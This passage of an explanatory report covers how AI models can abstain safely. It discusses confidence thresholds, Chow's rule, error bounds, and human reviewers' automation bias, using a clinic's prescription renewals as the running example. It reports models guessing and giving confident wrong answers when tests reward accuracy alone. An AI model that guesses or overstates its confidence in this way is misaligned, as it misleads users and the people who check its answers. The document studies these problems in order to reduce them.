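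Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model, does better than the early results would suggest, though far from perfectly. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) gave it scientific questions with data and included "the provided data are insufficient" as a possible answer. It chose this option 59% of the time when the data were removed, and never when they were present. When the data were removed and the option wasn't offered, it gave the expected answer 85% of the time, so it may have guessed or recalled many of the answers. Those answers might be right, but a reader would wrongly take them as findings from the data.

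### Declining when the model lacks the knowledge

Recent models have improved more at declining factual questions they cannot answer. Artificial Analysis measures this with a "hallucination rate", the share of false answers among all responses that were not correct. A model with a low rate mostly declines when it cannot answer correctly. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* reported a rate of 91% for Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has a rate of 4% on the harder set of questions from October 2026.

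A hallucination rate describes one point on a model's risk-coverage curve. In the October results, Gemini 4 Carbon gave far fewer false answers than Claude Fable 5.1, but it also fully answered fewer questions. Carbon may be better at spotting its own errors, or it may just have a stricter threshold for answering. Finding out which would require comparing the two models at equal coverage. Developers can move a model along its curve without improving it. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 declines factual questions less often than Mythos 5 did and gives more correct and more incorrect answers, with a slightly lower net score.

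### Confident mistakes

In the example of 100 renewals, one of the 50 most confident answers is wrong. Raising the threshold enough to exclude it would also exclude every right answer with a lower score. If the clinic halved coverage again, to the 25 most confident answers, and the error was still among them, selective risk would rise from 2% to 4%. If the model were more confident in the wrong answer than in any other, the clinic could exclude it only by having the model abstain on all 100 renewals.

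Such errors are common in some current models. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) measured models' stated confidence in answers they had to find in documents. When other material obscured the evidence, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol gave 123 answers with a stated confidence of 60 or more. Of these, 118 were between 90 and 100, and 22 of those 118 were wrong. Rejecting answers below 90 would have caught only 4 of the 26 errors. Claude Fable 5 spread its confidence more widely and was closer to calibrated.

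Repeated sampling misses any mistake that the model makes every time. Phillips and colleagues found a large cluster of trivia questions on which Qwen3 4B gave the same answer in every sample. Some of these answers were false, but all had zero entropy, so no entropy threshold can separate the false ones from the rest. This puts a floor on selective risk, the error rate among the questions the model answers. With Ministral 8B on biomedical questions, filtering by entropy could not bring that rate down to 15% unless the model answered hardly anything.

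The probe gave different scores to answers with identical entropy and often rated the false ones as riskier, so adding it lowered the floor. It could do this because it was trained on answers marked right or wrong. It will still miss mistakes unlike those in its training set. These experiments covered short answers from small models, and Phillips and colleagues caution that larger models may fail differently.

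Suppose the clinic's model has learned from many web pages the false claim that a certain blood-pressure tablet is safe in pregnancy. The model gives the claim a high probability, repeats it in ten samples out of ten, states 98% confidence, and judges it true when asked to check. All four scores agree because they draw on the same mistaken belief. A rule in the renewal software that sends every request from a pregnant patient to the pharmacist would stop the error however confident the model was.

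## Where should the threshold for abstaining be set?

The best threshold for a clinic depends on how bad an error is compared with a deferral. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, Chow (1957) worked out the rule for setting the threshold in machines that read printed characters and can leave a smudged one to a person. Engineers now call it Chow's rule.

### Chow's rule

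Let p be the probability that the model's answer is right, E the cost of an error and D the cost of deferring the case. Answering costs (1 − p) × E on average, because the clinic pays E only when the answer is wrong. Deferring costs D. The model should therefore answer only if (1 − p) × E is less than D, which means

p > 1 − D/E

Suppose an error costs $500 and a pharmacist's review costs $20. The confidence threshold for answering is then 1 − 20/500, or 0.96. At 97% confidence, answering costs $15 on average, which is less than a review. At 95%, it costs $25, so the model should defer to the pharmacist.

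This assumes that the pharmacist is always right. If she errs on 2% of the requests she receives, each deferral costs another $10 on average (2% of $500), so D rises to $30 and the threshold falls to 0.94. If a request that arrives on Saturday night also has to wait until Monday, and the wait does $70 of harm on average, D rises to $100 and the threshold falls to 0.80. The formula still applies when D differs from case to case, as in the version of the rule in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023).

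The rule gives extreme thresholds for the clinic's other tasks. An error in an appointment letter, caught or uncaught, costs $10 on average. A review also costs $10, so the threshold is zero and the model should send every letter. An error in an opioid renewal costs $40,000 on average. With a $10 review by a pharmacist who makes no mistakes, the threshold is 0.99975. The clinic would have to check many thousands of renewals to learn whether any confidence score was that reliable, so leaving opioids off the allowlist is simpler.

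Chow's rule is optimal if p is the true probability of a right answer. In that case the clinic could also calculate its error rate without checking answers, using the share of cases rejected at each threshold, as Chow showed in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). *Multiple Reject Thresholds* reports that when the probabilities are only estimates, the rule no longer gives the best balance between errors and rejections, and separate thresholds for different classes of case can do better. But the rule does not need the exact value of p. With a threshold of 0.8, the decision is the same whether p is 0.88 or 0.96, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out. A score that is badly calibrated away from the threshold still works if it puts each case on the correct side.

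### Penalties for wrong answers in tests and training

The same arithmetic lies behind a proposal for scoring language models. Kalai and colleagues, who blamed hallucination partly on tests that reward guessing, suggested in 2025 that each question should come with a stated confidence target, t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A model that is right with probability p can expect

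p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

points from answering. This is above zero only if p is greater than t. Targets of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 correspond to penalties of 1, 3 and 9 points.

The clinic's costs fit the same scheme. Deferring costs $20, so a right answer saves $20, while a wrong one costs $480 more than deferring, which is 24 times the saving. A target of 0.96 gives the same penalty, since 0.96/0.04 = 24.

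Some human exams already penalise wrong answers, including India's entrance exam for engineering colleges. Kalai and colleagues want the penalty written in the question so that a model can adjust to it. If the penalty is left out, no model that makes mistakes can be best for both a trivia game and a clinic, which call for different penalties.

A later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), tested the idea by giving four leading models of late 2025 the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA and stating the scoring rule each time. The models abstained more often as the target rose, but not nearly enough. At the two higher targets, which correspond to penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so always replying "I don't know" would have scored higher.

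They also tried a simple remedy: having the model answer twice and abstain if the two answers disagree. With ordinary scoring, this cut errors but lowered accuracy, so a developer who wanted a high accuracy score would leave it out. When the scoring rule was stated, a version of the remedy raised every model's score at every penalty, including zero. At zero, the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

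Few benchmarks have adopted the proposal. In the 2026 version, Kalai and colleagues still say that the vast majority of popular tests mark answers only as right or wrong. The net score that Artificial Analysis publishes is an exception. It deducts one point for each wrong answer, which amounts to a target of 0.5. That target suits a user who loses as much from a wrong answer as she gains from a right one, but it is far too lenient for clinical use.

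Researchers have begun to train models with such penalties, with mixed results. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues worked mainly with Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized open model. They multiplied the reward above by 1 − t, so at a target of 0.85 a right answer earns 0.15 and a wrong one loses 0.85.

In an early round of experiments, they compared this reward with one that gave a point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. They then scored the models trained on each reward with penalties for errors. Training with penalties gave the higher score for all three models they tried, on both sets of questions. On trivia, Qwen3-14B averaged 0.034 points per question after training with penalties and about −0.133 without them. This supports the claim that models learn to guess when training rewards guessing. But Qwen3-14B trained with penalties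 was not demonstrably better than the original model with a filter that withheld its low-confidence answers.

The main experiment tested several refinements of the training in twelve runs, and none produced a reliable gain. The stated target also had little effect on the trained models. Raising it from 0.65 to 0.85 lowered coverage by only about two percentage points, even in models whose reward had not depended on the stated target. One difficulty is that the training method compares the rewards of several attempts at the same question. If none of the attempts is an abstention, a higher target lowers all the rewards equally, and the differences between them stay the same.

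Terven and colleagues had more success when they left the model unchanged and trained a second copy to judge which answers to release. They trained this selector on 8,000 answers that software had marked right or wrong. On new trivia questions, averaged over the two targets, coverage rose from 20% with the simple filter to 31% with the selector, and the error rate among released answers fell from 23% to 14.5%.

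The gain did not carry over to NQ-Open, a second set of factual questions. The selector still beat the filter on average, but 43% of the answers it released were marked wrong, and its score was slightly below zero. Some of the answers marked wrong were right but worded differently from the answer key. Correcting the grades of those that a person reviewed brought the score closer to zero but did not show that the selector was better than abstaining on every question.

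### Choosing a threshold from measured errors

The 0.96 threshold from Chow's rule works only if the model's confidence is calibrated. According to *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018), the probabilities cannot be known exactly in practice. When Terven and colleagues treated Qwen3-14B's raw self-verification scores as probabilities, the filter released 71% of the model's trivia answers, and 36% of those were wrong. Calibrating the scores on 500 other questions left the answers' ranking unchanged but cut the share released to 20% and the error rate among released answers to 23%.

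The harm from a wrong answer or a needless abstention can be as hard to estimate as a probability. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives the example of an autopilot, where it is hard to say how bad a needless disengagement is. Its method instead lets the user choose a tolerable error rate, then looks for the threshold that meets it with the highest coverage, meaning the share of cases the model answers. The confidence score only has to rank the answers, because the method measures the error rate at each threshold by checking real answers.

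The simplest way to do this is to take some cases with known answers, try several thresholds, and pick the loosest one with an acceptable error rate. But a threshold can look good by luck, particularly if the clinic tries many of them. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, published a procedure in July 2026 that allows for luck:

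1. Choose the highest acceptable selective risk, α, and an acceptable chance of ending up above it, δ. List K candidate thresholds before looking at any results.
2. Run the model on held-out cases with known answers. For each case, record the confidence score and whether the answer was wrong.
3. For each threshold, count the answers it would release, n, and the errors among them, k.
4. Calculate an upper bound on the true error rate at each threshold, so that the chance of the true rate being above the bound is at most δ/K.
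5. Discard every threshold whose bound is above α, and use the loosest of the rest. If none is left, the target is unattainable with this model, score and set of cases.

The bound in step 4 is the error rate b at which k or fewer errors in n answers would be just barely plausible. Formally, b solves

Σ C(n, j) × b^j × (1 − b)^(n − j) = δ/K, summing over j from 0 to k

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j answers out of n. Dividing δ by K allows for the number of attempts. If each of five bounds has at most a 1% chance of being too low, the chance that any of them is too low is at most 5%.

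Suppose the clinic wants a selective risk of at most 5% and accepts a 5% chance of missing this target. A pharmacist checks the model's answers to 1,000 past requests, and the clinic tries five thresholds.

| Coverage | Errors among released answers | Observed selective risk | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 of 500 | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| 60% | 17 of 600 | 2.8% | 4.8% |
| 70% | 27 of 700 | 3.9% | 5.9% |
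| 80% | 40 of 800 | 5.0% | 7.1% |
| 100% | 120 of 1,000 | 12.0% | 14.6% |

If the clinic went by the observed rates, it would choose 80% coverage, where the true rate is about as likely to be above 5% as below it. The procedure gives 60%, so the clinic gives up 20 percentage points of coverage to be fairly sure that the true rate is below 5%. More data would reduce that loss. With 10,000 checked requests and the same observed rates, the bound at 70% coverage would be 4.4%, and the clinic could use that threshold.

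Dong and Shinnou tested the procedure on seven open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. They randomly split the questions in half 100 times, using one half to choose the threshold and the other to test it. Qwen2.5-14B got 8.8% of trivia questions wrong when it answered all of them. With a target of 5%, the procedure found a threshold in every split, and the model then answered 62% of the questions and got 4.0% of those wrong. With a simpler but looser formula for the bound, the procedure never found a threshold. An older model, Vicuna-7B, got 41% of common-sense questions wrong, and the procedure never found a threshold for the 5% target with either formula.

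Dong and Shinnou proved the guarantee for δ/K but used δ in their experiments. They justify this with fixed-sequence testing, which tries thresholds in a set order and stops at the first failure. But their published algorithm goes through every threshold and keeps the loosest one that passes, which makes it more likely to keep one that passed by chance. When very few thresholds pass, those that do may have passed by chance. For Vicuna-13B on common-sense questions, only 14 of the 100 splits produced a threshold at the 5% target, and the average error rate in those was 5.5%.

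Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, tested a similar procedure that chose among 100 thresholds without dividing δ by 100. It should have exceeded a 10% error limit in at most 5% of trials, but for three small models it did so in 9% to 11%. Salem and colleagues attributed this to the small number of calibration questions. The missing correction or chance variation among the test questions could also explain it.

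Geifman and El-Yaniv had used the same kind of bound nine years earlier for image classifiers. Their algorithm does a binary search, which halves the range of possible thresholds at each step, so it tests only about 13 thresholds on 5,000 images and can divide δ by 13. Without abstaining, one network misclassified about 6.5% of small photographs in ten categories. With a target error rate of 1%, it answered 79% of new photographs and got 0.9% of those wrong. On a harder set with 1,000 categories, the model answered almost 60% of the images, and they could guarantee with 99.9% probability that the right category would be among its top five guesses for at least 98% of those.

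Conformal risk control is a related method that often gives a different guarantee. In its usual form it limits an average loss over all cases, such as the share of all requests that end in a wrong released answer. The clinic would count the errors at each threshold, add one for the unknown new case, and require that

(errors + 1)/(cases + 1) ≤ α

For 1,000 requests and a limit of 5%, this permits up to 49 errors, so the clinic could use 80% coverage, which produces 40 errors. Terven and colleagues stress that this is not the same as limiting selective risk, the error rate among released answers. A model that released only 100 of 1,000 answers and got 40 of them wrong would also pass, even though 40% of the answers patients received would be wrong. Salem and colleagues use the same name for a procedure that does limit selective risk, so a buyer should ask a vendor which of the two error rates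 its guarantee limits.

### What the guarantee does not cover

The guarantee limits the number of errors, not the harm they do, so the clinic should set a separate target for each task class.

It also assumes that new cases come from the same mix as the calibration cases, and that the model and its instructions stay the same. Salem and colleagues chose a threshold for Qwen3-4B on school science questions, with a 10% limit on errors. When they changed the prompt so that the model reasoned step by step, 20% of the answers released at the old threshold were wrong. Choosing a new threshold using answers to the new prompt lowered the error rate to 7% but cut coverage from 67% to 36%. Rewording the original prompt more formally made almost no difference. A clinic cannot easily predict which edits matter, so it should check the threshold again after each one.

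Some mismatches only make the system too cautious. When Salem and colleagues chose thresholds on a much harder set of questions and used them on the science questions, Llama 3.1 8B answered 29%, compared with 70% at a threshold chosen on science questions. Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 4B answered none. Random mistakes in the answer key had a similar effect. When one label in ten was wrong, the share of questions Qwen3-4B answered fell from 85% to under 9%, and its true error rate also fell.

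### Groups that do worse when a model abstains

The guarantee also holds only on average across all patients, and abstaining can widen the gap between groups. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) studied classifiers on five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text, each containing a misleading cue. For instance, patients with fluid around a lung often have a chest tube, so a model can learn to rely on the tube. It then misses patients with fluid but no tube, who may not yet have been diagnosed or treated.

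Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the models abstained more, but accuracy for the worst-performing group rose less or fell. On a test of whether one sentence implies another, reducing the share of cases the model answered from 100% to 50% raised that group's accuracy from 65% to 75%, while the next-worst group's rose from 77% to 95%. When the task was to identify hair colour in celebrity photographs, the worst group's accuracy fell steadily as the model abstained more. Within that group, the model was more likely to be wrong when it was more confident.

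Jones and colleagues explain this with the margin, which is the model's confidence, counted as positive when its answer is right and negative when it is wrong. With a threshold of 1, the model abstains whenever the margin is between −1 and 1. Suppose the margins in one group follow a bell curve centred at 0.5 with a standard deviation of 1. Abstaining raises the model's accuracy on this group from 69% to 82% of the questions it answers. If the curve for a second group is centred at −0.5, accuracy falls from 31% to 18%, because abstaining removes most of the right answers and leaves the confident mistakes. The gap between the groups grows from 38 percentage points to 64.

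A stricter threshold therefore does not fix a model that is usually wrong about some group. Jones and colleagues got better results by training models to be about equally accurate across groups before any abstention. Abstaining then helped every group. This training requires knowing each example's group, which a clinic may not have recorded. The models were image and text classifiers that predate today's language models, but the arithmetic of the margin applies to any confidence score.

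The clinic can instead choose a threshold for each group. Salem and colleagues tested this with questions grouped by difficulty rather than by kinds of people. They chose a single threshold using equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then tested it on a mix in which half the questions were hard. Errors exceeded the 10% limit in 47% of trials for Qwen3-4B and 32% for Llama 3.1 8B. With a separate threshold for each difficulty level, errors never exceeded the limit for these two models. For Gemma 3 4B, whose confidence scores were poor, errors exceeded the limit in 11% of trials even with separate thresholds.

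The full method also handles groups that are too small to certify. It arranges the groups in a tree, for example all requests, then requests in Spanish, then Spanish requests about blood pressure. Each group gets its own threshold, with δ divided by the number of groups. A request goes first to the narrowest group with a certified threshold. If its score is below that threshold, it may still be accepted in a broader group, at a threshold chosen from similar leftover cases.

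In 500 trials with an unchanged mix of questions, this method never exceeded the limit for Qwen3-4B or Llama 3.1 8B. Coverage fell from 85% to 48% for Qwen and from 70% to 48% for Llama. Salem and colleagues call this drop modest, but Qwen's error rate was 1.8% against a limit of 10%, so the method withheld many answers it could have safely released. On a harder test, the models answered almost no questions. Separate thresholds alone had already solved the problem of the changed mix for the two better models, and a clinic with a few large groups might reasonably use only those.

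Even when error rates are equal across languages, service can differ. If the model is less confident about requests in Spanish, more of them will wait for the pharmacist.

### When reviewers are scarce

The threshold also determines how much work the pharmacist gets. At the 60% coverage chosen above, 400 of the 1,000 weekly requests go to her. If she has time for only 200, the queue grows by 200 a week. The clinic cannot shorten it by taking drugs off the allowlist, because she would have to handle those requests too.

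Chow's 1957 paper also considers this problem. As an alternative to minimising cost, it minimises the error rate for a given rejection rate. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* describes a similar approach, bounded abstention, which minimises cost while keeping the share of rejected cases below a set level. For the clinic, this means deferring the 200 least confident requests and accepting the resulting selective risk. The observed risk is 5.0%, but the clinic can be confident only that the true risk is below 7.1%.

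The clinic can then use Chow's rule to check whether more reviewing would be worth paying for. Suppose the model has a 90% chance of being right on the least certain request it still answers. Answering that request costs $50 on average and deferring it would cost $30, so deferring it would save $20. The clinic should buy more of the pharmacist's time until the threshold reaches 0.94, where the saving disappears.

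In a week with many unusual requests, a fixed threshold sends more of them to the pharmacist, and the queue grows. A limit on reviews keeps the queue the same length, but the model answers more of the doubtful requests itself. A clinic that limits reviews therefore needs a plan for those weeks, such as borrowing a pharmacist from another branch.

### Learning to defer

So far the pharmacist's error rate has been the same 2% for every request. In reality, some requests that are hard for the model are easy for her, and others are hard for both. Jones and colleagues cite several methods that learn to abstain on the cases a human expert is more likely to get right. Researchers call this learning to defer. If h is the probability that the pharmacist is right about a particular request and R is the cost of her review, deferring costs R + (1 − h) × E. The model should answer if

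p > h − R/E

If a review costs $20 and an error costs $500, the model should answer unless the pharmacist is at least four percentage points more likely to be right. For a pharmacist who is right 98% of the time, this gives the earlier threshold of 0.94.

Suppose the model has a 90% chance of being right about a request that mentions a rare drug interaction, and the pharmacist has a 99% chance. The rule sends the request to her because 0.90 is below the threshold of 0.95 for this request. For another request, which includes a blurred photograph of a handwritten label, the model has an 80% chance of being right and the pharmacist 82%. A single threshold of 0.94 would send this request to her at an expected cost of $110, although letting the model answer would cost $100. Because both costs are high, the clinic would do better to ask the patient for a clearer photograph. Learning to defer will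 not include that option unless somebody adds it to the choices.

To estimate h, the clinic needs a record of the pharmacist's own decisions on many kinds of request, together with the right answers. Most workplaces have the decisions but not a reliable record of which were wrong. The estimates are also specific to one person and workload, so they may be out of date when she leaves or her queue doubles. If the clinic also trains the model alongside the deferral rule, training can improve the model on cases that are hard for her at the expense of those she handles well. This makes better use of the pharmacist and the model together, but when she is on holiday, the model would be weak on the cases she usually handles.

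## Do people catch the errors that reach them?

The clinic's calculations so far have used two invented figures for its pharmacist, who catches 90% of the errors in the answers she reviews and decides 98% of deferred requests correctly. A clinic that overestimates these rates may give its model far too much to do. The figures also describe two different jobs, checking answers the model has given and deciding requests it has declined to answer.

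### Reviewing the model's answers

People who check a machine's output often trust it too much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this automation bias, which it defines as relying too heavily on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error it causes. In an error of commission, a person accepts wrong advice, as when a pharmacist approves a double dose because the model recommended it. In an error of omission, the person misses a problem because the system did not flag it.

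*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 randomized trial in Pakistan, tested 44 physicians who had all completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. The researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations for half of the physicians. This group scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the group that received error-free advice. About 70% of physicians in both groups consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The scores average all six cases, so the drop was probably larger on the three with flawed advice. But both groups had access to the model, so the trial cannot show whether bad advice was worse than none.

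In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers each worked on six tasks with an AI coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not reveal. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functions. The programmers caught and fixed 28 of the 71 defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. The seven advanced programmers caught 57% and the six beginners 17%, but people who often used AI agents did no better than those who seldom did.

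Physicians were much better at resisting a model's wrong answers when its citations didn't seem to support them. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions, then showed them a model's answer with citations. Accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. But in 48 cases, the physician had been right and the model was wrong. Physicians who saw no support in the citations kept their own answer in 23 of 25 of these cases, while those who thought a citation supported the model kept theirs in only 8 of 23. These are small numbers, and the two sets of questions may have differed in other ways.

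Some studies found less harm. In the lung pathology trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and only 12 readings met the strict definition of harm from adopting its error. In an experiment described in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, wrong advice with a persuasive explanation did not lower physicians' accuracy, but it lowered laypeople's accuracy by about 21%. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that pathology experts replaced a correct judgment with the model's wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%. The 560 include assessments where the model was right, so the rate among its errors was higher.

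Reviewers can also reject right answers. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a newer trial in which AI advice did improve physicians' diagnoses, but physicians with that advice still did not reliably beat the model alone. If the clinic's pharmacist catches 18 of the model's 20 errors in 1,000 renewals but wrongly changes 2% of the 980 right answers, she removes 18 errors and adds about 20.

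### Deciding the cases the model declines

Developers often evaluate selective prediction by simulation, assuming that people handle a deferred case as they would without the model. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) tested this assumption with 198 people, who judged whether photographs from the Serengeti contained an animal. The model had deferred every photograph. People who saw only the photograph were right 58.4% of the time. Accuracy rose to 61.9% when people were also told that the model had deferred, perhaps because they expected a hard case and concentrated more.

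Showing people the model's prediction lowered their accuracy. On photographs the model got wrong, people who saw only its prediction were right 42% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Wrong predictions misled people more than right ones helped, because people already tended to agree with the model when it was right. A clinic that defers a request might therefore do better to withhold the model's tentative answer.

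The people in this experiment also received only hard cases. In a broader set of photographs, individual volunteers had been right 96% of the time. On the deferred photographs that the model got wrong, people who did not see its prediction were right 50.5% of the time. The comparison is rough because Bondi and colleagues chose the deferred photographs so that the model would be right on exactly half, but people and the model clearly struggled with the same images.

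A pharmacist who is right about 98% of all requests may be right about a smaller share of the deferred ones. If she errs on 10% of them, an average deferral costs the clinic $70 instead of $30, and the confidence threshold from Chow's rule falls from 0.94 to 0.86.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) reports a less welcome effect of abstention in a study of 259 clinicians. The clinicians treated hypothetical patients with acute respiratory failure, which can have up to three causes at once, each with its own treatment. A model gave a separate prediction for each cause. For one group, the software hid the wrong predictions, along with a few right ones, and showed a message that the model deferred to the clinician. The table covers the decisions where the software hid, or would have hidden, a prediction.

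| What the clinicians saw | Right treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The model's predictions | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| A message that the model deferred | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Deferring prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed treatments. The difference between 62% and 55% could be due to chance, but the rise in missed treatments was statistically significant. Every clinician in the deferral group had ticked a box confirming that a deferral expressed no opinion. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some still read it as a sign that the condition was absent, or gave more weight to the causes the model did show. Missed treatments rose by 2 percentage points among clinicians who had used decision-support software before and by 13 points among the rest, but the study was too small to test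 this difference.

The two experiments differ in which of the model's answers people could see. In the Serengeti, the model deferred a whole photograph, while in the hospital cases it deferred one cause and gave its answers for the others. If a patient asks for three drugs and the model is unsure of one, the clinic could send the pharmacist the whole request without any of the model's answers, though neither study tested this.

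### Why better models can be harder to check

People miss things more often when those things are rare. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* found that mammography readers missed cancers when 1% of cases had cancer, but found the same cancers when 50% did. They read the 1% set during their ordinary work and the 50% set in a laboratory test, so lack of effort is an unlikely explanation. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% of images or fewer.

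As models improve, errors become rarer, and people may catch a smaller share of them. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, an experiment with a simulated model that marked letters in images, people did better overall when the model was more accurate, but they also accepted more of its false alarms. Suppose the clinic's model improves from 20 errors per 1,000 renewals to 5, and the pharmacist's catch rate drops from 90% to 60% because she sees fewer errors. Two errors per 1,000 renewals reach patients in either case, so they don't benefit from the improvement. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that checking can therefore become more expensive as models improve, and cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises with the AI's accuracy.

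The remaining errors may also be harder to see. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that training a model on human approval removes the errors people notice and leaves those they don't. The paper supports this claim with a plausible argument rather than a measurement.

A thorough check can take as long as the task. Programmers studied by Dissanayake and colleagues spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, although some of the extra time went into repairing the defect. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) measured the effect of partial checking by having an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, look for a single wrong figure in financial briefs. The reviewer caught a third of the errors with one lookup in the company's accounts and all of them with nine. When agents write code faster than people can read it, software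 teams have little time for thorough checks, and reviewers may check less. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to an AI's output when it is harder to corroborate.

### Does skill fade?

A pharmacist who no longer handles routine renewals may gradually lose the skill she needs to review them. The best-known evidence for this kind of loss comes from a colonoscopy study. After clinics introduced AI that highlights possible growths, experienced doctors working without it found precancerous growths in 22.4% of procedures, down from 28.4% before. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) sets out the objections: the study followed only 19 doctors, the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and other measures of detection did not fall significantly.

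A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after they used AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of procedures before using AI and 27.2% after. This counts against a large, rapid loss of skill, but these doctors had each performed only about 180 procedures with the AI, and the result is statistically consistent with a true fall to about 23%. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, told Scientific American that the loss of skill still needed confirmation.

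*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports a randomized experiment with 585 people. Those who had practised fraction problems with an AI solved fewer problems than the control group once they no longer had the AI. This short-term effect on people who were practising is weak evidence about a pharmacist with 20 years of experience. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) proposes a better test, in which an employer introduces a checking tool to its teams in random order and periodically measures how well they work without it.

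### Designs that help reviewers

Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance, according to the research that *Trusting the Tool* summarizes. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 experienced teachers scored teaching videos before seeing an AI's scores, which included 26 planted errors. Given one planted error and one correct score, there was a 77% chance that the teachers agreed less with the error. No teachers saw the AI's scores first, so the experiment cannot show how much the order helped. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study also answered first, but most still gave up a right answer when a citation seemed to contradict it. People who decide first also have to do the whole task themselves, so the clinic might reserve this approach for its most dangerous task classes.

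*Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations help when they make checking much easier than doing the task alone. The clinic's software could show the previous dose and the latest kidney test next to the model's recommended dose so the pharmacist can compare them at a glance. A citation to a long guideline is less useful because she has to read the guideline carefully. Some lawyers skipped that kind of check and cited invented cases in court filings.

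Planting known errors makes errors less rare, which can help people catch the real ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students search for a letter T that appeared in 10% of displays. Adding displays with a planted T, and pointing it out afterwards, helped the students find more of the real ones without raising more false alarms. When there were two possible targets, the benefit for each depended on how often the researchers had planted it. A clinic that plants only wrong doses should therefore not expect its pharmacist to become much better at noticing drug interactions.

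### Measuring the catch rate

Airports already use planted targets to test reviewers. Becker and colleagues describe a system, mandatory in many countries, that projects images of guns or explosives into X-rays of passengers' bags. Screeners learn at once when a threat they detected was fake, and have to retrain if their score for the month falls below a set standard.

A clinic could do something similar:

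1. Collect real errors the model has made in each task class, and sort them by severity.
2. Insert them at random into the pharmacist's normal queue, with software that stops any planted error she approves from reaching a patient.
3. Record the share she catches, the share of right answers she wrongly changes, and the time she takes.
4. Separately, mix in old deferred requests with known answers to measure how well she decides those.

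The clinic needs to plant enough errors to trust the result. If the pharmacist catches 45 of 50, her observed catch rate is 90%, but her true rate could plausibly be 80%. For a patient who renews an opioid prescription monthly, the risk of death stays within HSE's limit of one in 10,000 a year at a 90% catch rate, but rises to about one in 8,300 at 80%.

Planting errors also makes errors more common, so the pharmacist probably catches a larger share of them during the test than she otherwise would. If the clinic stops planting errors after a month, it can no longer rely on the catch rate it measured.

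Planted errors also cover only the kinds people already know about. To look for others, a second pharmacist can decide a random sample of approved requests again without seeing the earlier answers. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI developers keep a similar record of the defects found in AI-written work, their severity, what kind of review the work had received, and how long each defect took to find. Such a record gives only a minimum count of errors, because it leaves out any that the second reviewer also misses.

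## How much evidence should a task class need before it is admitted?

If the clinic's model has renewed blood-pressure tablets well for several months, the clinic may want it to renew thyroid tablets too. The model should still be tested on thyroid renewals first, because skill at one of these jobs may not carry over to the other as it almost certainly would for a pharmacist.

### Predicting from similar tasks

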